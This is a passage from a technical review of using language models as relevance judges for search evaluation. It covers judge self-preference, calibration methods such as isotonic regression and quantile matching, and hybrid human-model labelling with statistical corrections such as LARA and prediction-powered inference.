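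Soboroff also asks why anyone who believed a model to be a good judge would not simply use it as the search system. The obvious reason is cost. At the October 2026 prices that Agichtein and colleagues reported for Claude Sonnet 5.5, grading 100 passages costs between 5 and 23 cents. A research group can easily afford that for 50 test topics, but a search engine could hardly pay it for every query. Soboroff considers the expense an engineering problem that better hardware and smaller models will probably solve. Until then, an expensive judge can usefully compare cheap systems that perform well below the judge's own level. But developers may train the cheap systems on the judge's labels, as Microsoft did when it retrained parts of Bing's ranking on labels from GPT-4. The comparison is then less reliable, because the systems may inherit the judge's errors.

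### Using different models to rank and to judge

The simplest remedy would be to judge with one model and rank with another. Meng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether this works. They took eight re-rankers and used them as relevance judges on the five TREC DL collections. The re-rankers came from three families:

- **monoT5**, in three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, prints "true" or "false" for a query and passage.
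- **RankLLaMA**, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, produces only a score.
- **Rank1**, with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning before it prints "true" or "false".

All eight models had learned to rank from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of queries and passages that also supplied the TREC DL passages. To use them as judges, Meng and colleagues either took a model's "true" or "false" output as the label or counted a passage as relevant if its score reached a threshold they had chosen on a different year's collection. The table shows results from the first method for one model from each of the two families that allow it, with UMBRELA on GPT-4o for comparison. Tau is calculated from rankings of the official runs by mean average precision over the top 100 results.

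| | DL 2019 | DL 2020 | DL 2021 | DL 2022 | DL 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kappa with assessors** | | | | | |
| UMBRELA | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| monoT5, 3B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Rank1, 14B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| **Tau for the official runs** | | | | | |
| UMBRELA | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| monoT5, 3B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
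| Rank1, 14B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that re-rankers can outperform UMBRELA in 40% to 50% of cases. They seem to count a collection as a success if any re-ranker did well on it. Individually, the six re-rankers that print a label had a higher kappa than UMBRELA in one of 30 comparisons and the same kappa in two. But all three Rank1 models beat UMBRELA on system rankings in 2022 and 2023. Programs built only to rank can thus judge relevance nearly as well as a widely used judge, which supports the first step of Soboroff's argument.

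To test for favouritism, Meng and colleagues then had the eight re-rankers judge nine systems: BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each re-ranker. Each judge tended to give the highest scores to its own system and to those using re-rankers from the same family. The smaller and larger RankLLaMA models, for example, each ranked their own system first and the other's second.

A judge is almost mathematically certain to favor itself here, because each re-ranker sorts passages by the same score that decides its labels and so places nearly everything it labels relevant ahead of everything else. The scores that judges gave to other families are more informative. monoT5 and RankLLaMA rated each other second best and rated Rank1 much lower, in some cases close to BM25 alone. Because monoT5 is built on a Google model and RankLLaMA on a Meta model, a researcher might reasonably have expected their judgments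 to be independent. Their shared training data may explain the agreement, and so may the fact that neither reasons before it answers.

The assessors' labels partly support this preference. Rank1 also scored below the other two families on those labels, but well above BM25, so the judges from the other families exaggerated a real difference. On DL 2019, mean average precision by human labels was 0.25 for BM25, 0.40 for the smallest Rank1 and 0.46 for the smaller RankLLaMA.

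The human labels may be unfair to Rank1 in the way that Soboroff concedes. On DL 2021, assessors had never judged 24% of the passages in the smallest Rank1's top ten, compared with 3% for the smaller RankLLaMA, and unjudged passages are scored as not relevant. Meng and colleagues think many of them are probably relevant. If so, Rank1 scored lower because it found relevant passages that the systems in the original pool had missed.

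Judging with an unrelated model still helps to some extent. UMBRELA, which runs on GPT-4o, scored BM25 about as the human assessors did, whereas the monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges overestimated it. But models from different developers may still make the same errors. Dietz adds that combining several models, hiding the labels or varying the prompt gives no lasting protection, because search developers can build the same techniques into their systems. A judge may therefore stop being independent of the systems it evaluates, and only new human judgments of the current systems would reveal the change.

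## Calibrating a model's judgments against human labels

A fairly small sample of human labels can correct a relevance judge's average bias. Improving how the judge ranks documents by relevance is harder and usually takes labels for the topic being judged. When Agichtein and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 64 labels per topic, its agreement with assessors rose clearly on TREC DL but hardly at all on two collections with detailed topics.

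Researchers can use human labels to move the threshold between two grades, shift or stretch the score scale, or rescale the model's confidence. These corrections only reinterpret the judge's output. Researchers can also change the judge itself by putting labels in the prompt or training a model on them.

### Correcting the scores but not the order

Suppose a model and a human assessor grade the same 100 passages. The model's average grade is 1.20 and the assessor's is 0.64, so the model's mean bias is +0.56. The table shows two ways to correct it.

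| Judge's grade | Passages | Assessor's average | After isotonic regression | After quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3 |

Isotonic regression replaces each of the judge's grades with the assessor's average for the same passages, but never maps a higher grade to a lower value. The averages for grades 1 and 2 break this rule here, so the method merges the two grades and gives both 0.5. The corrected grades average 0.64, the same as the assessor's. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that isotonic regression always preserves the average of the labelled sample.

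Quantile matching gives the judge's grades the same distribution as the assessor's:

corrected grade = F_H⁻¹(F_J(*j*))

F_J(*j*) is the share of the judge's grades that are *j* or lower, and F_H⁻¹ gives the lowest grade at which the assessor's grades reach that share. Suppose the assessor gave 62 passages a 0, 20 a 1, 10 a 2 and 8 a 3. Of the judge's grades, 80% are 2 or lower. Of the assessor's grades, 62% are 0 and 82% are 1 or lower, so the judge's 2 becomes a 1.

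The judge grades two passages for a new query. Passage A answers the query, while passage B only repeats the query's words. System P returns A first, and system Q returns B first.

| | Assessor | Judge | After isotonic regression | After quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Passage B | 0 | 3 | 2.0 | 3 |

The judge's grades wrongly favor Q before and after either correction. A mapping that keeps the grades in order cannot put A above B, but it can change a comparison that depends on several documents, because nDCG uses the size of the grades. If position is ignored, two passages that the judge graded 2 total 4, while a pair graded 3 and 0 totals 3. After isotonic regression, the totals are 1.0 and 2.1, which reverses the comparison.

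If a judge graded at random, isotonic regression would map all its grades to roughly the human assessor's average grade, which would expose the problem. Quantile matching would still produce a realistic mix of grades, because it ignores which passage got which grade.

Isotonic regression can narrow the range of scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three language models scored diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel did. The researchers fitted isotonic regressions to 330 of the panel's scores. This raised the models' scores, but the maximum was still 5, so the scores for good and very good diagnoses ended up closer together.

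*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared quantile matching with more than a dozen other methods. Its five datasets contain ratings of answers, summaries and conversations, not search results. Quantile matching cut the judges' median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The median rank correlation with human ratings, pooled over all the methods, was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Calibration therefore brought the judges' grades closer to people's but did not improve how well the judges ranked the items.

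Calibration required few labels. For methods that fit all their labels at once, using ten times as many labels reduced the error by only about 4%. But no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset in which every item has its own scoring criteria. Search relevance judgments may be hard to calibrate for the same reason, since what counts as relevant changes with every topic.

The same approach works for confidence. Temperature scaling converts a probability to log-odds, divides by a number fitted to the labels and converts the result back. If that number is 3, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.68. This corrects overconfidence, but a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so temperature scaling cannot correct a judge that leans towards "relevant". Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can correct both problems.

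A correction can reorder documents if it uses more than the judge's score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* improved the ranking by adding response length, because judges often favour long responses regardless of quality. A relevance judge's correction could similarly include the share of the query's words that a passage contains.

More inputs require more labels, however. Seven judges that each answer yes or no can produce 128 combinations of answers, and a table with a separate correction for each combination needs labels for all 128. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler formulas for combining up to seven judges. The simpler formulas had lower error in 16 of 20 pairings of a dataset with a number of labels. With enough labels, tables did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a specific combination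 of six judges' answers.

### One scale for different queries

A single mapping works for all queries only if a score means the same thing for each of them. Scores that come from comparing documents don't meet this condition, because the best of 150 documents gets a high score even if all of them are poor. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to put such scores on one scale. They did the work at Cohere, which sells re-rankers and funded the study. Two of the 14 re-rankers they tested are Cohere's.

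The method has four steps:

1. A language model scores a query's documents in groups of ten. A statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, combines the differences between these scores into one raw score per document.
2. The language model answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. The easiest asks whether it is on the query's topic, and the hardest whether it treats the topic in depth.
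3. Item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who took different tests, treats the documents as test-takers and the questions as test items. It estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. It also estimates a scale and an offset for each query, so that calibrated score = scale × raw score + offset.
4. The calibrated score gives the probability that a document passes each question. A weighted average of the five probabilities replaces the human grade in nDCG.

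For example, the top documents for two queries might both have a raw score of 6. If both scales are 1 and the offsets are −3 and −8, the calibrated scores are 3 and −2. With the values that Schmidt and colleagues estimated for the question of whether a document directly answers the query, the first document would have a 93% probability of passing and the second a 4% probability.

The scale is always positive, so the documents for any one query stay in the order of their raw scores. The method fits the scale to the language model's own answers and uses human labels only to test the result. If the model answers the five questions too leniently, the calibrated scores will be too high.

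In the main test, 46 paid graders assessed 2,268 documents without knowing which re-ranker had returned them. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.54 to 0.80 after calibration. The increase may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the graders answered questions much like those the model answered.

On TREC DL, independent NIST grades showed a significant difference for 14 of the 91 pairs of re-rankers in 2019 and for 37 in 2020, and the new metric favoured the same re-ranker in all of these pairs. The metric is less reliable for close comparisons. When two re-rankers' scores on a query differed by less than 0.02, the human graders agreed with the metric only 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

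The new metric also risks circularity, because it may favour re-rankers trained on language models' preferences. The company ZeroEntropy trained two re-rankers this way, and they moved from the last two places to the first two under the new metric on NanoBEIR, a set of 13 small search benchmarks. However, the human graders preferred ZeroEntropy's results in 79% of the 66 comparisons where the new metric scored a ZeroEntropy re-ranker higher and the benchmark's labels scored its rival higher.

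### Labelled examples in the prompt

The easiest way to change the judge itself is to show it some labelled documents, but this does not always help. Gienapp and colleagues gave five models eight labelled passages for each DL 2020 topic, four relevant and four not, and tried two prompts. With one prompt, alpha rose by about 0.03 for four of the models but fell from 0.49 to 0.32 for Ministral-3, the smallest. With the UMBRELA prompt, alpha rose from 0.33 to 0.47 for Ministral-3 and stayed the same or fell slightly for the other four.

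In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) tested examples in a more realistic setting. They assumed that people judge the top three results of every run, and had Llama-3.1-8B label the rest of each run's top ten. They then checked whether the combined labels led to the same conclusions about which runs differ significantly as the full human labels did. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if all the conclusions match and 0 if they match no better than chance.

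| | DL 2019 | DL 2020 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for the top three only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| With model labels, no examples | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| With model labels, one relevant example | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| With model labels, three relevant examples | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's labels made the evaluation worse than using human labels alone. Adding a single relevant example to each prompt made them useful on TREC DL. On TREC-8, an older collection with much longer documents, human labels alone still gave the best results, though a current frontier model might do better there than Llama-3.1-8B, which is small.

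Otero and Parapar also had a model turn the labelled examples into a written description of what counts as relevant, much as Keller and colleagues did. They report that this worked better than giving the model the examples themselves, especially on TREC-8, where a few full documents nearly fill the prompt.

### A classifier for each topic

Researchers can train a model instead of prompting it. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) found that training Llama-3.1 on human labels raised its agreement with assessors.

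Gienapp and colleagues train a separate classifier for every topic. They add a small set of new weights, called a LoRA adapter, to the ranking model monoT5 and train the adapter on one assessor's labels for one topic. The original weights stay fixed, so all the topics can share them. The adapter is meant to learn that assessor's habits closely, which developers normally try to prevent. Most of the training passages are irrelevant, so an error on a relevant passage counts 19 times as much as an error on an irrelevant one.

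On DL 2020, classifiers trained on 64 to 256 labels per topic agreed with the assessors at an alpha of 0.81 to 0.88. Prompted models, including those given eight examples, had an alpha of 0.32 to 0.58. Agichtein and colleagues point out that this test favours classifiers that have learned how common relevant passages are in each topic, because the share of relevant passages ranged from 0% to 100%. On the 28 topics with more than 50 relevant passages, classifiers trained on 64 labels had an alpha of 0.68.

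The classifiers had a smaller advantage when used to rank systems. Gienapp and colleagues ranked the DL 2020 runs on each topic separately, using 256 human labels per topic and automatic labels for the other passages. For nDCG over the top 50 results, the average rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.96 to 0.97 for the classifiers and at most 0.87 for the prompted models. For the top ten results, the classifiers were often not significantly better than the best prompted models.

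A classifier for one topic cannot run a general search engine, so it is less likely than a prompted model to share errors with the systems it judges. Gienapp and colleagues warn against using these classifiers to build or train a search system, because that would amount to training the system on the test used to evaluate it.

### Programs that grade passages

Agichtein and colleagues' method, ExecJudges, uses a language model to write a program that judges relevance. Claude Opus 5.5 receives the topic, the official grade definitions, the usual share of each grade, a few labelled passages from other topics and five unlabelled passages from the topic itself. It writes a Python program of about 70 lines that looks for particular words, phrases, names and numbers.

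For TREC DL, the program checks whether each passage is on the subject, contains some answer, contains an exact answer, and is dedicated to the query. A fixed rule turns the results into a grade. For example, a passage on the subject with no answer gets a 1, and one with an exact answer that is also dedicated to the query gets a 3. Opus writes three programs independently, and the final grade is the average of their grades, rounded down.

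For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one of the programs checks for the organisation's name and for a sentence that mentions its founding together with 1865 or 1878. The three programs scored the passage about how the organisation adopted its name in 1878 as 1, 0 and 1. The average, 0.67, rounds down to 0, which matches the assessor's grade.

The programs fail when an answer is worded in an unexpected way. For "what is cold bridging", all three looked for phrases such as "thermal bridge". The assessor had given a 2 to a passage that explains how heat travels across uninsulated parts of a wall, but the programs gave it a 0 because it contains none of those phrases.

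In a variant called ExecJudges-L, the prompt also includes labelled passages from the topic, and Opus must write general rules that would reproduce their grades. Writing the programs costs between $0.17 and $0.49 per topic, and they can then grade any number of passages at no further model cost. With 16 labels, this is cheaper than using Sonnet 5.5 as a listwise judge once a topic has more than about 200 to 350 documents.

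### What labels for the topic bought

Agichtein and colleagues gave the same labels to ExecJudges-L, topic classifiers, and Sonnet 5.5 used as a listwise judge. The table shows each method's agreement with the assessors, measured by alpha, on passages whose labels the method had not received.

| | DL 2019 | DL 2020 | DL 2021 | DL 2022 | DL 2023 | Robust04 | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
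| **Sonnet 5.5** | | | | | | | |
| No labels | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 16 labels | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 64 labels | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| **ExecJudges** | | | | | | | |
| No labels | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 16 labels | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 64 labels | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
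| **Topic classifier** | | | | | | | |
| 16 labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Using 64 human labels raised Sonnet's alpha by 0.10 to 0.15 on the TREC DL collections, but by less than 0.01 on Robust04 and TREC-COVID. Many of the figures come from single runs, and Agichtein and colleagues treat differences below 0.04 between such runs as ties, so there is no evidence of improvement on those two collections.

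Their topics include a description and a narrative, which may already give Sonnet most of the information it could get from the labels. On TREC DL, it has only the query. Running Sonnet on Robust04 with and without the narratives would test this explanation.

Sixteen human labels helped ExecJudges more than they helped Sonnet on every collection. With those labels, ExecJudges did better than Sonnet on DL 2019 to 2022, about equally well on DL 2023, and slightly worse on Robust04 and TREC-COVID. The labels mainly helped it recognise good passages. Of the DL 2019 passages that assessors had graded 3, it gave 26% a grade of 0 without the labels and only 1% with them.

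Sonnet remained too lenient even with human labels. On DL 2021, 16 labels reduced its mean bias as a pointwise judge from +0.34 to +0.25. ExecJudges' bias fell from +0.12 to +0.03.

The classifiers did much worse with 16 labels than Gienapp and colleagues' did with at least 64. On Robust04, much of the problem was the threshold. Only 3.5% of the test documents were relevant, but more than half of the training labels were, so the classifiers judged far too many documents relevant. When Agichtein and colleagues set the thresholds to produce the correct share of each grade, alpha rose from 0.13 to 0.39.

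These gains take a fair amount of human labeling. A TREC DL 2019 topic has about 215 judged passages, so 64 labels are about 30% of the assessors' judgments for a topic, and 16 labels are about 7%.

### Which passages to label

The first few labels help most. Four labels, one for each grade, raised ExecJudges' alpha by 0.05 to 0.10 on the first three TREC DL collections, more than half the gain from 16 labels. Going from 12 to 16 labels added at most 0.02.

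The choice of passages to label matters as much as the number. Labelling the three passages with the highest BM25 scores changed alpha by no more than 0.03, which could be chance. Using 64 labels for the top BM25 passages produced only a little over half the gain from 16 labels spread across the grades. Passages that closely match the query's words may include few clear examples of some grades, so they show less about where the assessor sets the boundaries between grades.

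Picking one passage of each grade requires knowing the grades first. Agichtein and colleagues could do so because NIST had already judged the passages, and they describe their results as showing how much labels can help. On Robust04, an average of nine of the 16 labelled documents were relevant. In the test documents, 3.5% were relevant, and at that rate an assessor would have to read about 260 random documents to find nine relevant ones. Reading the top search results first would find them sooner, but getting 16 useful labels can still take far more than 16 judgments.

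Labels from an unrepresentative sample can make a judge worse than one built without labels. In another test on DL 2020, the 64 labeled passages for each topic included fewer than five relevant ones, while half of the test passages were relevant. Programs written with these labels accepted only about a quarter of the test passages, and their alpha on yes-or-no labels was 0.33 to 0.38, compared with 0.50 for programs written without labels. Telling Opus that relevant passages were under-represented in the sample recovered part of the loss.

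Correcting the judge's errors on the labelled passages did not help either. Opus revised its programs using the errors they had made on the 16 labelled passages, and the error rate on those passages fell from around 10% to between 3% and 4%. But alpha on the other passages barely changed, because the revisions had fixed particular cases without improving the general rules.

### New topics, models and documents

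A correction to the scale carries over to new topics better than a rule about what is relevant. The correction that Zhuang and colleagues fitted to labels from 2019 also helped in 2021. When Agichtein and colleagues used a single program for all topics, alpha was between −0.09 and 0.12 on the first three TREC DL collections. They also had Opus write guidelines based on ten labelled topics, which slightly lowered agreement on the other topics from the same year. Gienapp and colleagues consider it invalid to use a classifier on any topic but its own, however similar.

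In Rubric-Calibrated Preferences, Schmidt and colleagues found that the difficulty of the five questions carried over well to datasets they had left out of the fit, but they still had to estimate a new scale and offset for every query.

The right correction also depends on the type of document. Rounding down made ExecJudges more accurate on TREC DL, where individual programs tended to grade too high. On TREC-COVID, the programs graded too low, so rounding down made the error worse. Rounding to the nearest grade instead would have raised alpha from 0.51 to 0.58.

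Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied this problem in a different task, where models state the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted corrections on one kind of question, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarising. Platt scaling fitted this way did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new task. Some of this difference may come from the method, since Platt scaling has two numbers to estimate and temperature scaling has only one. They also prove that a correction can be perfect for one task and badly wrong for another even when the tasks' scores and average accuracy are identical, so detecting the error requires labels from the new task.

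The correction also has to be refitted when the model changes. On the first three TREC DL collections, the programs that Opus wrote graded slightly too high on average. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote the programs from the same prompts, they graded 0.14 to 0.48 too low. A correction that lowered the grades from Opus's programs would have increased the errors of GPT-OSS-120B's programs.

Finally, the correction may not suit every system under evaluation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examined measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model it evaluates. Even moderate differences in those rates between models distorted the results, affecting comparisons between models more than any single model's score. In search, a correction fitted to the results of word-matching systems could similarly be wrong for neural ones, so the labelled sample should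 include documents from each kind of system being compared.

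## Dividing the work between models and human assessors

People can improve a model's relevance judgments without changing how the model grades. They can judge the documents the model is least sure about, or measure its average error on a random sample and correct the final score by that amount. The correction works even if the model is badly biased, and a few dozen labelled queries may be enough. Judging the documents the model is least sure about helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

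### Sending uncertain documents to people

When a model labels every document and people judge those where its two most probable grades are closest, they may check the wrong documents if the model is biased. Suppose a lenient model gives some passages a 50% probability of relevance when only 10% of them are relevant, and gives others 80% when only half are. People would check the first group, even though labeling all of it "not relevant" would be right 90% of the time. The second group needs checking more, because its passages are as likely to be relevant as not.

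Takehi and Sakai (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, a paper written with Voorhees and Soboroff of NIST, developed a method called LARA to deal with this:

1. The model gives every document a probability for each grade.
2. An assessor judges the document with the smallest gap between its two most probable grades.
3. A logistic regression uses all the human labels so far to correct the model's probabilities.
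4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, using the corrected probabilities, until the budget for human labels runs out. Every remaining document gets its most probable grade after correction.

To test LARA, the researchers took four TREC collections that NIST had already judged, hid the labels and revealed only as many as a given budget allowed. Llama-3.1-70B supplied the probabilities. The researchers compared the resulting ranking of systems with the ranking from the full human labels. The table shows tau for the 131 systems of TREC-8 and, in brackets, the largest number of places that any system fell. With the model's labels alone, tau was 0.79 and one system fell 99 places.

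| Human labels (share of all judgments) | 170 (1/512) | 1,357 (1/64) | 5,427 (1/16) | 43,415 (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only, starting with each run's top results | 0.55 (95) | 0.70 (88) | 0.88 (22) | 0.98 (6) |
| Model, with people judging random documents | 0.79 (98) | 0.79 (97) | 0.80 (94) | 0.90 (73) |
| Model, with people judging its least certain documents | 0.79 (98) | 0.79 (94) | 0.82 (89) | 0.91 (49) |
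| LARA | 0.85 (82) | 0.88 (50) | 0.90 (20) | 0.98 (9) |

LARA's advantage at the smallest budget must come mostly from the corrected probabilities, because the 170 human labels replaced only 0.2% of the model's labels. With so few human labels, LARA is mainly a way to calibrate the model. With larger budgets, its lead over human judging alone nearly disappears.

How much LARA helps also depends on the model. On Robust04 and TREC-COVID, the model's labels alone gave a tau of 0.95, and human labels for a sixteenth of the documents raised it by only about 0.01. On TREC-7, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached a tau of only 0.58 on its own. LARA with this model did worse than human judging alone at every budget from 1/64 upwards, so a weak model's labels can be worse than treating every unjudged document as not relevant, as human judging alone does.

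Improving the prompt can help as much as adding many human labels. On TREC-8, a prompt based on the one by Thomas and colleagues raised the model's tau from 0.79 to 0.87 without human labels, close to what LARA achieved with 1,357 labels and the original prompt. But it lowered tau slightly on the other three collections, and there was no way to know where it would help without human labels.

### When wrong labels are as confident as right ones

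Suppose a judge labels 1,000 passages and gets 200 wrong. People check the 200 labels with the lowest confidence and correct any errors.

| How well confidence identifies errors | Errors among the 200 checked | Errors left | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 40 | 160 | 84% |
| Moderately | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| Perfectly | 200 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, people would do just as well checking 200 labels at random. The small models tested by Yu and colleagues may be close to this case, since their average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong labels. LARA can't fully solve this problem, because its regression takes only the model's probabilities as input.

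The errors that remain may also be more harmful than the ones people correct. If a model confidently accepts passages that repeat the query's words, assessors who review only uncertain labels never see those passages, and the search systems that return them keep their unfair advantage. Assessors could find such errors by checking a random sample of all labels, including confident ones.

### Correcting an average instead of the labels

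A random sample can also correct a system's score without correcting any more labels. The method is called prediction-powered inference:

corrected estimate = model's average over all documents + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

Suppose a model labels 60% of a large set of documents relevant. On a random sample, it labels 58% relevant and people label 41% relevant. The corrected estimate is 60% + (41% − 58%) = 43%.

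The same sum can be written as 41% + (60% − 58%). Most of the estimate then comes from the human average. The model only adds two points, because it judged a slightly smaller share of documents relevant in the sample than in the whole set.

An approximate 95% confidence interval for the estimate is

± 1.96 × √(*s*²(difference) / *n* + *s*²(model) / *N*)

Here *n* is the number of documents in the sample and *N* is the total number of documents. The first variance, *s*²(difference), measures how much the gap between human and model labels varies from document to document, and the second measures how much the model's labels vary. Suppose we sample 400 of 10,000 documents, and two judges have the averages above but make different errors.

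| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accepted in the sample | 84 | 72 |
| Wrongly rejected in the sample | 16 | 4 |
| Corrected estimate | 43% ± 4.7 | 43% ± 4.0 |

The human labels alone would give 41% ± 4.8, so Judge A's 10,000 labels add almost no precision. Both judges overestimate by 17 points on the sample, but Judge B's errors vary less. Prediction-powered inference removes a constant bias without reducing precision, but it cannot remove the variation in a judge's errors.

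Multiplying the two-point adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1 can make better use of a judge like A. The estimate stays correct on average, and the interval can narrow. With the best weight and a very large number of model labels, 100 human labels give as precise an estimate as 100 / (1 − ρ²) human labels would alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and model labels. That is equivalent to 133 human labels at a correlation of 0.5, 196 at 0.7 and 526 at 0.9. The savings are therefore modest unless the model agrees closely with people.

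*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends checking this squared correlation before relying on the method. It also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the documents later used for the correction, because the judge would then fit those documents unusually well and the correction would underestimate the judge's errors on other documents. The paper's software, evalstats, does not report corrected results when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

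### Why the sample must be random

The correction assumes that the model errs on the sample about as often as it does on everything else. If people label only the top search results, where more documents are relevant, the model might overestimate by only 5 points on that sample. The corrected estimate would then be 55% instead of 43%, and the interval would not reveal the mistake. LARA deliberately picks difficult documents for people to label, so its human labels are unsuitable for the same reason.

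Random sampling does not require giving every document the same chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, describe an audit of a relevance judge at Meta. Users of the company's social network Threads can write requests such as "more NBA news", and the judge labels posts as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to the request. From 48,876 judgments made in July 2026, the researchers drew a random sample within each label:

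| Judge's label | All judgments | Sample | Judgments that each sampled one represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 32,526 | 90 | 361 |
| Partly relevant | 14,138 | 120 | 118 |
| Irrelevant | 2,212 | 90 | 25 |

A simple random sample of 300 posts would have contained only about 14 that the judge labeled irrelevant. Sampling 90 such posts gives a better estimate of how often the judge wrongly rejects posts, and weighting each sampled judgment by the value in the last column restores the true proportions.

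Three raters who did not know the judge's label assessed each post. All three agreed on only 118 of the 300 posts, and another rater decided most of the rest. The judge's "relevant" labels were right 94.4% of the time, with a 95% interval from 88.8% to 98.9%. The interval is this wide because the estimate uses only the 90 posts in the first row.

### Confidence intervals for search scores

In *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024) applied prediction-powered inference to search, averaging over queries instead of documents. They used the model's labels to score every query and human labels to score a random sample of queries again. They then used the average difference between the two scores in that sample to correct the model-based average for all queries.

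The researchers tested this on BM25's results for TREC DL and Robust04, with FLAN-UL2 as the judge. Its labels inflated BM25's DCG over the top ten results from 8.25 to 12.93 on TREC DL and from 2.71 to 4.32 on Robust04. The researchers repeated the experiment 500 times with different samples of queries and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true score.

Prediction-powered intervals reached the intended 95% coverage with fewer than 20 labelled queries on TREC DL and fewer than 40 on Robust04. A standard method that uses only human labels needed at least 40 on TREC DL and about 100 on Robust04. However, the prediction-powered intervals were wider than the standard ones on TREC DL and about as wide on Robust04. With such a weak judge, their main benefit was reliability with few labelled queries.

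Oosterhuis and colleagues developed a second method, based on conformal risk control, which uses the model's probability for each grade. It makes an optimistic version of every judgment by removing some probability from the lowest grades, and a pessimistic version by removing some from the highest. For example, if a model gives the grades 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average grade is 0.70. Removing 0.2 from the bottom and rescaling raises the average to 0.88, and removing 0.2 from the top and rescaling lowers it to 0.38. The method scores the search system with both versions, and uses human labels to choose how much probability to remove so that the true score falls between the two scores 95% of the time.

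This produced the narrowest intervals and needed fewer than 30 labelled queries on TREC DL and fewer than 50 on Robust04. Confident errors make the intervals wider, because the method has to remove more probability before a very confident judgment changes much. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the method can also give an interval for a single query.

Both methods remained reliable when the researchers deliberately corrupted the model's labels. Once the labels were worse than uninformative, the intervals became wider than those from human labels alone, but they still contained the true score at least 95% of the time.

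These corrections partly address circular evaluation, because human labels for a system's own results would reveal an inflated score and correct it, but people must judge some results from every new system. Judging the top ten results for 30 queries takes up to 300 judgments per system, or fewer if its results overlap with those of earlier systems. Thirty queries may also be too few to distinguish between the best systems, whose scores are often very close.

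### Filling gaps in human judgments

A new system often returns documents that nobody has judged, and the usual scoring treats these as not relevant. Keeping the existing human labels and having a model label only the missing documents can be less fair than having the model label everything. In an invented example, people have judged all of the top ten results from an old system, A, but only four of the top ten from a new system, B. The model labels every relevant document correctly but also labels half of the irrelevant ones as relevant. If it labels only the missing documents, these errors can raise System B's score but not System A's.

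| Number of top ten results counted as relevant | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything | 5 | 4 |
| Unjudged documents count as not relevant | 5 | 2 |
| Model fills the gaps | 5 | 6 |
| Model judges everything | 7.5 | 7 |

Of B's six unjudged documents, two are relevant and four are irrelevant. If the model judges only the documents that people haven't, its leniency raises only B's score, and B overtakes A. Both scores are too high if the model judges every document, but the order is right.

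Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, found this effect in conversational search, where a query depends on the conversation so far. They took 28 runs from a 2023 TREC track and treated each in turn as new, removing the human labels for passages that no other run had returned. They then had GPT-3.5 label those passages. The more of a run's top ten passages GPT-3.5 labelled, the further the run moved from its rank under human labels.

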